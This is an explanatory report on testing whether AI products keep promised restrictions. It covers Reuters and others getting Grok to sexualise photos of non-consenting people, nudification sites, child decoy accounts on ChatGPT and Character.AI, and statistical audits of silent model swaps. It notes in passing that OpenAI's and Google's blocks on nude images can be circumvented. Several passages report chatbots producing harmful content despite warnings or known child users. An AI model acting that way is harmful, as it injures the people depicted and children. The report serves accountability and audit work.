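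On 14 January X said it had also stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. Only subscribers would be able to create or edit images through the account. In countries where generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear was illegal, X would block it for both the Grok account and "Grok in X". TechSpot names the UK as one such country.

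The next day, the German broadcaster DW ran the headline *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), which was broader than the announcement. Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that X had not mentioned any measures for the standalone Grok site.

### What testers got from Grok afterwards

Reporters began checking within hours. Matthews reports that on the afternoon of 15 January The Washington Times found that free users could still edit images on X, although X had just limited this to subscribers. The Verge, a technology news site, tested from the UK, where the geoblock was supposed to apply, and could still use free accounts to undress real women in images, according to TechSpot.

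The services that X had not mentioned were even more permissive. WIRED and AI Forensics had already reported on 7 January that Grok.com produced fully explicit material. After the new restrictions, the AI Forensics researcher Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that he could still generate photorealistic nudity there, and that Grok Imagine would put a person from an uploaded photo into a bikini. Reporters at The Guardian uploaded photos of fully clothed, real women to Grok Imagine and asked for bikinis. The tool went further and made short videos of the women stripping, according to Diciu in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*. Although X had restricted its own generator, the reporters could post these clips on X, with no sign that anyone moderated them.

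A reporter for The Verge later tested Grok with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, where he didn't need an account. Grok sometimes blurred the result. Engadget suspected that xAI's filters now protected women but not men. One man's photos can't establish that, but they are a good reason to include both men and women in any set of test images.

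Reuters ran the most systematic test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In two rounds, nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and told it that the person had not consented.

| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
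|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successes in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. Grok therefore often complied despite such warnings, but we can't tell whether they had any effect, because Reuters did not report how many of the ten failed prompts included one.

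The second round began after Reuters had asked for comment, so it also tested how the company responded to a report of misuse. The rate fell, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. X and xAI did not say what they had changed when Reuters asked, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

The reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The refusals show that other companies could block such requests at the time, which is relevant to whether Grok's safeguards matched the state of the art. Grok's results also served as a positive control for the refusals, because they showed that the prompts were clear enough to produce the images on a product that allowed them.

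Grok's failures to produce an image are harder to interpret. For 24 prompts it produced no sexualised image of the person, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it did not respond, gave a generic error or generated pictures of somebody else. Some of these may have been safeguards and others ordinary faults. A tester who counted all 24 as refusals would probably overstate how much xAI was blocking.

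Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results are more relevant to X's promise about revealing clothing than to the EU's later ban. AI Forensics reported the most relevant evidence for the ban, from Grok.com.

| Surface | What X had announced by 14 January | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account, public posts on X | Subscribers only; no editing of real people into revealing clothing; geoblocks | AI Forensics: share of images with minimal clothing fell from 53% to under 10% |
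| Chatbot and editing tools inside X | Geoblocks where such images are illegal | The Washington Times: free users could still edit. The Verge: still undressed women in the UK, and later its own reporter |
| Grok app | Nothing | The Verge: undressed its reporter free of charge |
| Grok.com | Nothing | AI Forensics: photorealistic nudity. The Verge: worked without an account |
| Grok Imagine | Nothing | The Guardian: videos of real women stripping |
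| Grok chatbot, surface not specified | – | Reuters: 45 of 55 prompts, then 29 of 43 |

It is hard to say what caused the fall on the @Grok account, which looks like the one clear success. AI Forensics measured the lower figure on 13 and 14 January, so the restrictions announced on the 14th can hardly explain much of it. The subscription rule of 9 January had also changed who was asking. Verified users made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards, and paying customers posting under a verified account may have asked for different things. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards, which is plausible, but it counted what users published, not how often Grok granted a request. Running the same prompts before and after each change would have separated the effect of any safeguards from the effect of different requests.

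AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This confirms that Grok could still produce such material. The finding doesn't measure how often the images were non-consensual, because xAI allowed some adult content and many of the people shown may not have existed.

A day later, Euronews sent Grok a single prompt for a sexual image and got a refusal. Its reply included the statement that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it at the time, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. One refusal is weak evidence against dozens of successes in the same month. Grok's explanation is even weaker evidence, because a chatbot's account of its own restrictions is generated text that may not match what the product does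 in another interface or even for the next user.

### Grok since January

The most recent findings appear to date from June 2026, when WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED also found explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has said Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, so some of what WIRED found may have been within the company's rules.

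This review covered other people's results and involved no new mystery shopping. A link that opens in June shows that the company was still hosting the image, but the user may have made it months earlier. Social Media Today took the review to mean that Grok was still generating such images, which is quite likely given January's results.

This evidence doesn't show whether Grok complies with the EU's new ban, and xAI may have tightened the app and the website to prepare for it. A useful retest would run a fixed set of requests on every surface in the table, from connections inside the EU, using photos of consenting men and women. It would include requests for nudity, which Reuters left out. It would also need new comparisons with OpenAI's and Google's products. Both companies still block requests to show a person naked, but researchers have since found that users can get around these blocks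 (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, netzpolitik.org). The plain requests that Reuters made in January, which were refused, would not have revealed that weakness.

### Ten nudification sites on the day of the ban

Dedicated nudification sites are easier to test than Grok because they advertise the function. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, looked at ten of them for *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025). It found that Google's first results led straight to directories of such sites, while the Apple and Google app stores seemed to have no apps aimed specifically at making nudes. As with Grok, a tester who checked only the apps would have missed the websites.

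On 2 December 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published a test of the ten most-visited AI nudifier sites. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

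The testers gave each site a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, which they had made with AI.

| Result | Sites (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Rejected the picture because of its content | 0 |
| Began undressing it without payment | 8 |
| Showed a nude result free of charge | 6 |

Grüne (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament about the same analysis, says five sites produced free nude results, not six. The difference hardly affects the overall finding, but it shows why testers should define beforehand what counts as a result, for instance whether a partly blurred preview does, and keep a screenshot of each. The Greens also had a stake in the outcome, since they had campaigned for the ban and, as NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports, commissioned the research. But anyone can repeat most of this test in an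 afternoon, so readers don't have to rely on the testers' neutrality.

The two sites that required payment before starting had not refused, so without buying, the testers could not tell whether those sites still had the capability. Buying, however, would have meant paying a business that the testers believed to be illegal. The results cover all ten sites, but only nine were accessible on the morning of the ban, so the testers had probably tried at least the tenth before the ban applied. This makes little difference for a news story, but an authority that wanted to fine a site would need a result from 2 December or later.

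Opening a site is weaker evidence than receiving an image from it, because a site could load everywhere and still turn EU customers away at the next step. The missing site is uncertain evidence too. It was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU, so its operators may have taken it down because an EU authority could easily act against them. They may also have moved it to a new address, which only a repeat check would show.

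Using the sites as a customer also showed which companies they relied on. According to the Greens, all ten used the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Mantzarlis found that at least two sent photos to a model the sites labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download and modify. Even if the label is right, Alibaba is not necessarily in breach. Köver explains that under the new rules, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system.

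### What a synthetic photograph leaves untested

The ban applies only to images of "an identifiable person", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. An AI-generated photo shows no such person, so there is nobody whose consent is needed. The ten-site test shows that the sites will undress the figure in a realistic photo on request, but it does not directly show that they would do the same to a photo of a real person who had not agreed.

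An operator could use this gap by saying that its system recognises synthetic faces and lets them through, but demands proof of consent for real ones. This is technically possible, since AI-generated images increasingly carry marks that software can detect. Testers who use synthetic photos should therefore check them for such marks.

The defence is unlikely to be true of these sites, though. They say they can remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos, which suggests that they expect photos of real people. According to the Greens, nine of the ten mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly with a box to tick. A ticked box does not verify that the person in the photo consented. The synthetic photo is good evidence that nothing stopped the upload, and together with the advertising it is fairly strong evidence of what the sites are for. But Mantzarlis says only that it is unclear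 whether the sites can prevent non-consensual images.

Photos of consenting volunteers would close most of the gap. The volunteer is a real, identifiable person, and if someone else uploads the photo, the site has no evidence that the volunteer agreed. If the site produces a nude image anyway, its consent check has failed, even though the volunteer consented to the test. The Reuters reporters used this design when they submitted one another's photos to Grok and told it that the subject objected. Mantzarlis proposes either a similar, legally protected way to test nudification sites with real images donated for the purpose, or full access for regulators to how the sites process uploads. Whether testers may already use real photos depends on national criminal law.

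## Sock-puppet accounts and volunteer panels

A mystery shopper finds out what a company supplies to one customer. But a gated function may appear only for users with a certain age, country, price plan or history on the service, so a tester outside that group won't find it.

Researchers can cover more of these groups by creating sock-puppet accounts, which have invented profiles, or by recruiting a volunteer panel of real users who share what the product shows them. Many of the best examples come from social networks, chatbots and online shops, and test a company's promise rather than a legal ban.

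### Designing a sock-puppet study

The simplest design compares accounts that differ in one trait. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a small test of this kind on Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters made by other users. Reporters tried the same characters from accounts with registered ages of 14, 16, 17 and over 18. The three younger accounts couldn't open characters based on certain popular films or on real people such as Jeff Bezos, but the adult account could open all of them. Without the adult account, the reporters might have concluded that Character.AI had deleted the characters, when it was only withholding them from teenagers.

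A larger study starts by listing the traits that the company could plausibly use to decide who gets the function. For each trait, the researchers create accounts that differ only in that trait. Two accounts that differ in age, for example, should have the same country, price plan, device type and sign-up date.

Each account needs its own phone or clean browser, its own email address and, if the service asks for them, its own telephone number and payment card. Otherwise the company may link the accounts and treat them as one customer. Each account's IP address should match the country in its profile.

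A customer's history is the hardest trait to fake. If a company offers a function only to established customers, a one-day-old account won't reveal it. Researchers can script a few weeks of reading, buying or chatting on their accounts before the test, but this is slow, and the resulting history may still look unusual for a customer.

During the test, every account does the same things in the same order at the same time, because the company may change the product partway through the day. The researchers should also check that the service has registered the trait they are testing, such as age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a project published by Georgetown University's law school, looked for age-related data in the network traffic of Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI after sign-up. If the traffic showed that a service had classed a supposed 14-year-old as an adult, the researchers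 could not use that account to show how the service treats children.

Each profile needs at least two identical accounts. An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, and companies run experiments that give randomly chosen users a different version of the product. Comparing results from the identical accounts shows how much they vary when the profile stays the same.

Suppose a company has promised to block users under 18 from using a chatbot function. Researchers create eight accounts, two for each combination of age and price plan, and make the same 50 requests from each. The table gives invented figures for how many requests succeeded.

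| Registered age and plan | Account A | Account B | Gap between identical accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, free | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 16, paid | 24 | 28 | 4 | 26 |
| 25, free | 44 | 47 | 3 | 45.5 |
| 25, paid | 46 | 45 | 1 | 45.5 |

Identical accounts differ by up to four requests, so a difference of that size between profiles would mean little. But the 16-year-old profiles got the function about 20 more times on the paid plan than on the free plan, so the paid plan seems to weaken the age restriction. The plan makes no difference for adults, whose high success rate also serves as a positive control. Testing only free accounts would have missed most of the problem.

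If the company had promised that no minor would ever get the function, the 11 successes in 100 requests from free accounts would be enough to show that it broke the promise. The comparison is needed only to find out what the failure depends on. A real study would need more than eight accounts, because companies usually assign experiments by account, so all 50 requests from one account may reflect the same random assignment.

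### New Mexico's decoy accounts on Facebook and Instagram

In 2023, New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez's office ran an undercover operation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, using accounts that posed as users younger than 14. According to AAP, the accounts received sexually explicit material, adults seeking similar content contacted them, and prosecutors later charged several people. KQ2 reports that police arrested three men in May 2024, two of them at a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl. The investigators also recorded how Meta responded to the solicitations, according to PBS News.

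This was a decoy operation, not a controlled comparison like those in the table. The state did not need a comparison to show that adults could find and solicit children on the platforms, because each solicitation of an apparent child was evidence that they could. It would have needed comparison accounts to show, for example, that Meta's recommendations sent adults to children's profiles more often than to other people's.

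The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while hiding what it knew about the dangers. The decoys therefore tested a public assurance, as ProPublica's adverts had tested Facebook's promise about housing discrimination. According to techyes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict*, Meta called the state's investigation flawed and said it had been truthful about its products' safety.

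Investigators can make a decoy profile more attractive to predators than an ordinary child's, so the New Mexico accounts can't show how often a typical 13-year-old receives such messages. This weakness would matter a great deal if the state had used the accounts to estimate a rate, but it matters much less for showing that the danger existed and that Meta could have known about it.

In March 2026, a day after closing arguments, the jury decided against Meta on every count. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation for 37,500 violations on each of two counts, a total of $375 million. The state had sought close to $2 billion. TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case* reports that the jurors found deceptive trade practices and unconscionable conduct toward minors, and that Meta said it would appeal. It is unclear from the verdict how much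 the decoys persuaded the jurors, because the state also had internal Meta documents that it said acknowledged problems with sexual exploitation.

The second phase of the trial ended on 6 August 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, which will fund state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). He also ordered new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots, better age checks, and a bar on messages to minors from adults who are not their friends or followers (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The safeguards would apply only to children in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing them and has said it will appeal this ruling too.

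In October 2026 New Mexico won a further $25 billion from Meta in a separate case about Facebook users' privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

If the safeguards take effect, sock-puppet accounts would be a good way to check them. Researchers could create matching child accounts inside and outside New Mexico and see whether the protections appear only inside the state. To test the ban on messages, they could write to one of their child accounts from an adult account they also control, without involving a real predator.

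### Child profiles on ChatGPT and other chatbots

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, applied the decoy method to ChatGPT. In July 2025 the group's researchers registered free accounts for three invented 13-year-olds in the United States. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. On each account, the researchers entered 20 prepared prompts in a conversation of up to two hours. They judged 45 of the 60 answers harmful.

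They then sent each prompt to OpenAI's API 20 times, using a model intended to match the one in the app. They classed 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. A second researcher checked the classifications, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The headline figure of 53% measures how the model answered these prompts in general, not how ChatGPT treats teenagers, because the API requests did not come from the 13-year-olds' accounts. The app test did use those accounts, but no adult account made the same requests, so it can't show whether OpenAI treated the two ages differently. It does show that registering as a 13-year-old was not enough to prevent harmful answers, which is a serious finding in itself.

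The API gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of the 60 prompts, compared with 45 in the app, even though the researchers sent the API each prompt 20 times. The centre suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. But the researchers also held long conversations in the app and tried again after refusals, which could explain the difference equally well. Running the same isolated prompts in both places would have distinguished between these explanations.

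Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Their article, *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025), reports that ChatGPT typically gave warnings and then gave detailed and personalised plans. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk* reports that KIRO, a radio newsroom, ran its own test and confirmed some of the findings.

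Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, used a more controlled design to test whether chatbots act on their providers' rules against users under 13. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in 1,050 chats. Software typed messages into each chatbot's website without logging in, using a new private browser window for each chat so that no chat could affect the next. Some messages imitated children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, including their spelling, while others suited teenagers or adults.

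Some messages stated the child's age or school year, and others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning homework or favourite television programmes. After each message, the software asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Every chat ended with a harmless request for a poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot had blocked the user. The researchers repeated every test three times.

| What the supposed child revealed | Share of guesses under 13 |
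|---|---|
| A direct statement, in a short chat | 93% |
| A direct statement, late in a long chat | 99% |
| One hint | 19% |
| Several hints in a row | 42% |

None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Figueira and colleagues call this wilful ignorance, but the evidence doesn't go that far, because a chatbot that guesses "nine" when asked may not have passed that guess to any system that could close the chat. The researchers also tested only visitors without accounts, so a provider might still apply age checks to people who log in. But the study is strong evidence that a child without an account could open any of these websites, state their age and carry on.

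Voice products are harder to test. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) warns that evaluators can't assume their recording reaches the model unchanged, or that the model they tested is the one the product runs. It also found that a model's yes-or-no answer about whether a speaker is a child may contradict the age it gives when asked directly. Testers should therefore ask in more than one way, and rely more on what the product lets the user do than on the model's answers about the user.

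### Did Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat hold?

Character.AI made an unusually clear promise on 29 October 2025, when it announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It also said it would introduce age checks (Fortune, 2025). The promise followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

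Earlier tests provide a baseline. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), researchers spent 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children and counted 296 responses that involved grooming or sexual exploitation. In a statement to Mashable that ccstartup reposted, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, said the company couldn't comment on the test design because nobody had consulted it before publication. He added that it would adjust its controls if appropriate. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* also found that teenagers could easily reach sexual content on the app despite its safeguards for teenagers.

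The evidence from after the ban is mostly indirect. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says that the company enforces its age limits weakly and that anyone can easily sign up with a false age. Its evidence that young people still use the service is anecdotal and includes their TikTok posts about characters they have made.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected users' reports about companion chatbots. One person complained of losing access to an app because they were a minor. Another said a chatbot kept using sexual language after they told it they were underage. These reports suggest that restrictions stop some underage users but not all. They can't show how often the restrictions work, or whether any particular company has kept its promise.

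Australia's eSafety regulator reports that Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026 and removed chat from its under-18 version. This is good evidence that the company changed the product, but not that the checks correctly identify children. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, conceded that people can always get around age checks.

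A proper account test would check separately whether the company blocks teenagers who give their real age and whether its age-checking system detects those who claim to be adults. The first check needs an account registered to a 15-year-old, and the second needs one registered to a 25-year-old but used to chat like a 15-year-old. A third account, registered to an adult and used like one, would confirm that open-ended chat still works.

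Even this test would at first have missed some of the app's heaviest teenage users. According to Sherwood News, they could still have hour-long open-ended chats with their existing characters during a grace period of several weeks after the ban. A tester who registered a new account as a 15-year-old would have seen that the chats were closed, and only someone who had used the app for months could have shown that they were still open to some teenagers.

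The answer may also change if the company is sold. Character.AI's parent company has since entered bankruptcy proceedings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general told the court in October that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them. Testers will therefore need to repeat any test after a sale.

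### Citizen Browser: borrowing real people's accounts

A volunteer panel gives researchers access to accounts with real histories. The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology companies, set up one of the best-known panels in 2020. For its Citizen Browser project, it paid Facebook users across the United States to install a desktop program and log in to Facebook through it. The program regularly captured what Facebook showed them, including the groups it recommended, and removed personal details before reporters saw the data. The reporters knew each person's age group, sex, race and voting preference, so they could compare what Facebook showed different kinds of people.

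In October 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company had stopped recommending political groups. Leon Yin and Alfred Ng of The Markup checked this against the panel's December data and reported in *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups. It Didn't* (2021) that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel were political. Facebook later blamed technical problems.

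Most people whom The Markup invited declined to install the program, so those who joined were probably not typical Facebook users. This hardly weakens the finding, because Zuckerberg's promise to stop recommending political groups was not limited to typical users, and a recommendation to any user contradicted it. An unrepresentative panel would be a much bigger problem for an estimate of how many Americans saw such recommendations.

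The result does depend on what counts as a political group, and Facebook could have disputed borderline cases.

### Instacart: volunteers who all do the same thing

In a 2025 study, Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and the Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, tested whether Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, charged people different prices for the same goods. They asked 437 volunteers in four cities to put the same items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time, whereas The Markup had watched people's ordinary use of Facebook.

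*Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Because everyone checked prices at the same time, ordinary price changes during the day could not explain the differences.

The study could not show why a particular shopper got a particular price. Instacart said that the prices came from short, random tests and did not depend on personal data. Identical sock-puppet accounts could help check this claim. If Instacart assigned prices at random, they would vary as much among identical accounts as among accounts with different profiles. If it based prices on personal traits, identical accounts should mostly see the same price. Researchers had to subtract random variation in the chatbot example, but here it would be evidence for the company's explanation.

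In late December 2025 Instacart announced that it was ending price tests on its platform. Researchers could check this by repeating the study in the same shops, preferably with some of the same volunteers, since new ones might never have been part of a test. The repeat should cover several days and also include shops outside the original four cities. If volunteers still saw different prices for the same item at the same moment, Instacart would need to explain why. Uniform prices would support its statement, but only for those shops and days.

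### Choosing between invented and real users

Sock-puppet accounts are better than volunteer panels for finding out which user trait unlocks a capability, because the researchers control every trait. Their main weakness is that the company may detect them. Several new accounts that make the same requests within minutes of each other look suspicious, and the company may block them or show them a version without the prohibited capability. Many services also forbid false accounts in their terms. Even undetected accounts can give misleading results, because a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user writes, and an adult following a script may not write as a lonely 14-year-old would.

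In a volunteer panel, the product responds to real people, including long-standing customers, whom researchers cannot fake. But panels are usually small, and the people who join may differ from those who refuse. Volunteers may also behave differently because they know researchers are watching. If a company supplies a function to only one customer in a thousand, even a panel of 1,000 randomly chosen customers has more than a one-in-three chance of including nobody who has it.

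Privacy is a particular problem for chatbots because a chat history can contain a person's most private thoughts, while a Facebook feed contains other people's posts. State officials are trying to stop Character.AI from selling its users' chat histories, which they say include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). A research panel that collected the same conversations would create much of the same risk, but it could reduce that risk by collecting only what the study needs, such as whether open-ended chat is available, and leaving the messages on volunteers' phones.

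Employees would be the most useful panel members for studying emotion recognition at work, because they can see parts of the software that no outsider can buy. They could report whether their dashboard shows a mood score and whether it disappeared when the EU's ban took effect. But an employer might easily identify who sent a screenshot, so researchers would need to protect these volunteers more carefully than Instacart's shoppers.

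The two methods work well in sequence. If several panel members report a function that others can't find, researchers can look for what those members have in common, such as a country or a price plan. They can then build pairs of sock-puppet accounts that differ only in that trait to test whether it is the cause.

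## Probing the API by machine

A program can send an API thousands of requests in an afternoon and save every answer, while recruiting a volunteer panel may take researchers weeks. Investigators can use the answers to check whether a function still responds, whether the model changed when the company said it did, and whether the product still collects data without permission.

### Does the function still respond?

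The simplest check is to request the function as the developer manual describes and see what comes back. In June 2022, more than two years before the EU's emotion ban applied, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service, which analyses photos for other companies' software, would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. A check of that service has to cover all of these. Microsoft's stated reasons for dropping emotion inference were privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalising from facial expressions to feelings across regions and groups of people.

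Microsoft restricted access to these functions rather than deleting them. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, while existing customers could use the functions until 30 June 2023. A researcher who opened an account between those dates would have received no emotion scores, although older customers still could. Microsoft also kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

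The announcement is evidence of what Microsoft planned, not of what the API returned afterwards. To check the API's output, a tester would send a clear photo of a smiling face in two separate requests, one for emotion and one for head pose. Microsoft left head pose open to everyone, so a correct head pose result would show that the account and the photo work.

| Reply | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
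| Emotion scores that vary sensibly between photos | The function still works for this account |
| The same scores for every photo | A dummy value, kept for customers' older programs |
| An empty field | Switched off, or the software found nothing to report in this photo |
| "This account is not approved" | Gated |
| "Unknown attribute" | Removed from this version of the API, though the model may still exist |

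The same check would have shown whether the "isEthnic" field in Hikvision's manual still worked. Testers need to repeat it for each region and API version, because companies often keep old versions online for existing customers. Even after a company removes a named field, customers can still send the same photo to a general-purpose model and ask in plain words how the person feels.

Results from an API may not apply to the consumer product. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about the models they serve. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which exact model version the chatbot used. Even the same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for instance, by default adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a function that fails on Azure might work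 elsewhere.

### Did the model change when the company said it did?

If a company says it removed a capability by retraining its model on a certain date, outsiders can test whether the model's answers changed on that date. Answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so outsiders need to compare a set of answers from before the date with a set from after.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem called two-sample testing. The tester sends the same prompts before and after the supposed change and measures how similar the answers are. The simplest measure is to line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The tester then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

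MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

P is the set of old answers and Q is the set of new ones. The function k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all pairs. The formula adds the average similarity among old answers to the average similarity among new answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new.

Suppose each answer has 50 tokens. Two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new answers at 22, and an old and a new answer at 15. The MMD is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

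To find out whether an MMD of 12 is more than chance would produce, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two piles and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the answers have changed. This rule raises a false alarm in about one test in twenty, so anyone who runs the test daily would get around 18 false alarms a year and needs a stricter limit.

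Gao and colleagues used the method to check 31 commercial endpoints (API addresses that each serve one model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which were supposed to serve Meta's published Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's originals. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and note that no provider saw the results before publication.

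The researchers could use Meta's published models for comparison. Outside investigators have no copy of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, so they can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. An investigator testing a removal announced for 1 March therefore has to collect answers before that date.

### What a change in the answers means

Retraining a model tends to change its outputs well beyond the function it was meant to affect. Gao and colleagues further trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on continuing Wikipedia passages. They detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. If a company has retrained its model to remove emotion inference, as it claims, the model's answers about history or cooking will probably have changed a little too.

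Investigators can repeatedly run two sets of prompts, one that uses the banned function and one on unrelated subjects. If the answers to both sets change, the company probably replaced or retrained the model, or altered the system that runs it. If only the answers to the banned-function prompts change, the company more likely added a filter or instruction.

Neither result shows whether the function is gone. A new model may also have it, and a filter may completely block it in an old one. The investigator still has to request the function again after the change, and even if one of the most capable models refuses consistently, it may have the ability.

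If the company claims to have retrained the model but no answers change, there is good reason to doubt the claim, provided the test was sensitive enough. A test may miss changes made with LoRA, a technique that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found such changes hard to detect with every method they tried.

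Ordinary technical differences can also make an unchanged model look like a new one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two published models on their own computers and compared their answers to 100 prompts with those from commercial APIs serving the same models. They set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which should produce identical answers. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

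Real faults can also make it look as if a company has replaced a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester comparing answers from before and during that period might have concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model. Also in 2025, the version of Grok on X behaved differently on three occasions because somebody had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

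### When only some requests go to another model

A company might also send only some requests to a different model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full model with answers from a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely flag an unchanged model.

Later methods compare the API with a copy of the model that the tester runs locally. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable patterns of requests, so that a dishonest provider could not easily spot it and switch back to the genuine model.

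*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how unlikely each answer is according to a local copy of the model. If an honest provider has chosen different settings, all the scores shift together. The method corrects for this shift and counts the answers whose scores are still extreme, which probably came from another model. On each of the 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests.

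In most settings, TokenRhythm's method also detected a provider that took 10% of its answers from a substitute. But when the requests imitated ordinary use, it always missed one substitute, an older release of the same model. The earlier methods of Gao and Zhu did worse. After TokenRhythm adjusted both to tolerate honest providers' settings, neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. Because TokenRhythm made those adjustments itself, the comparison may favour its own method.

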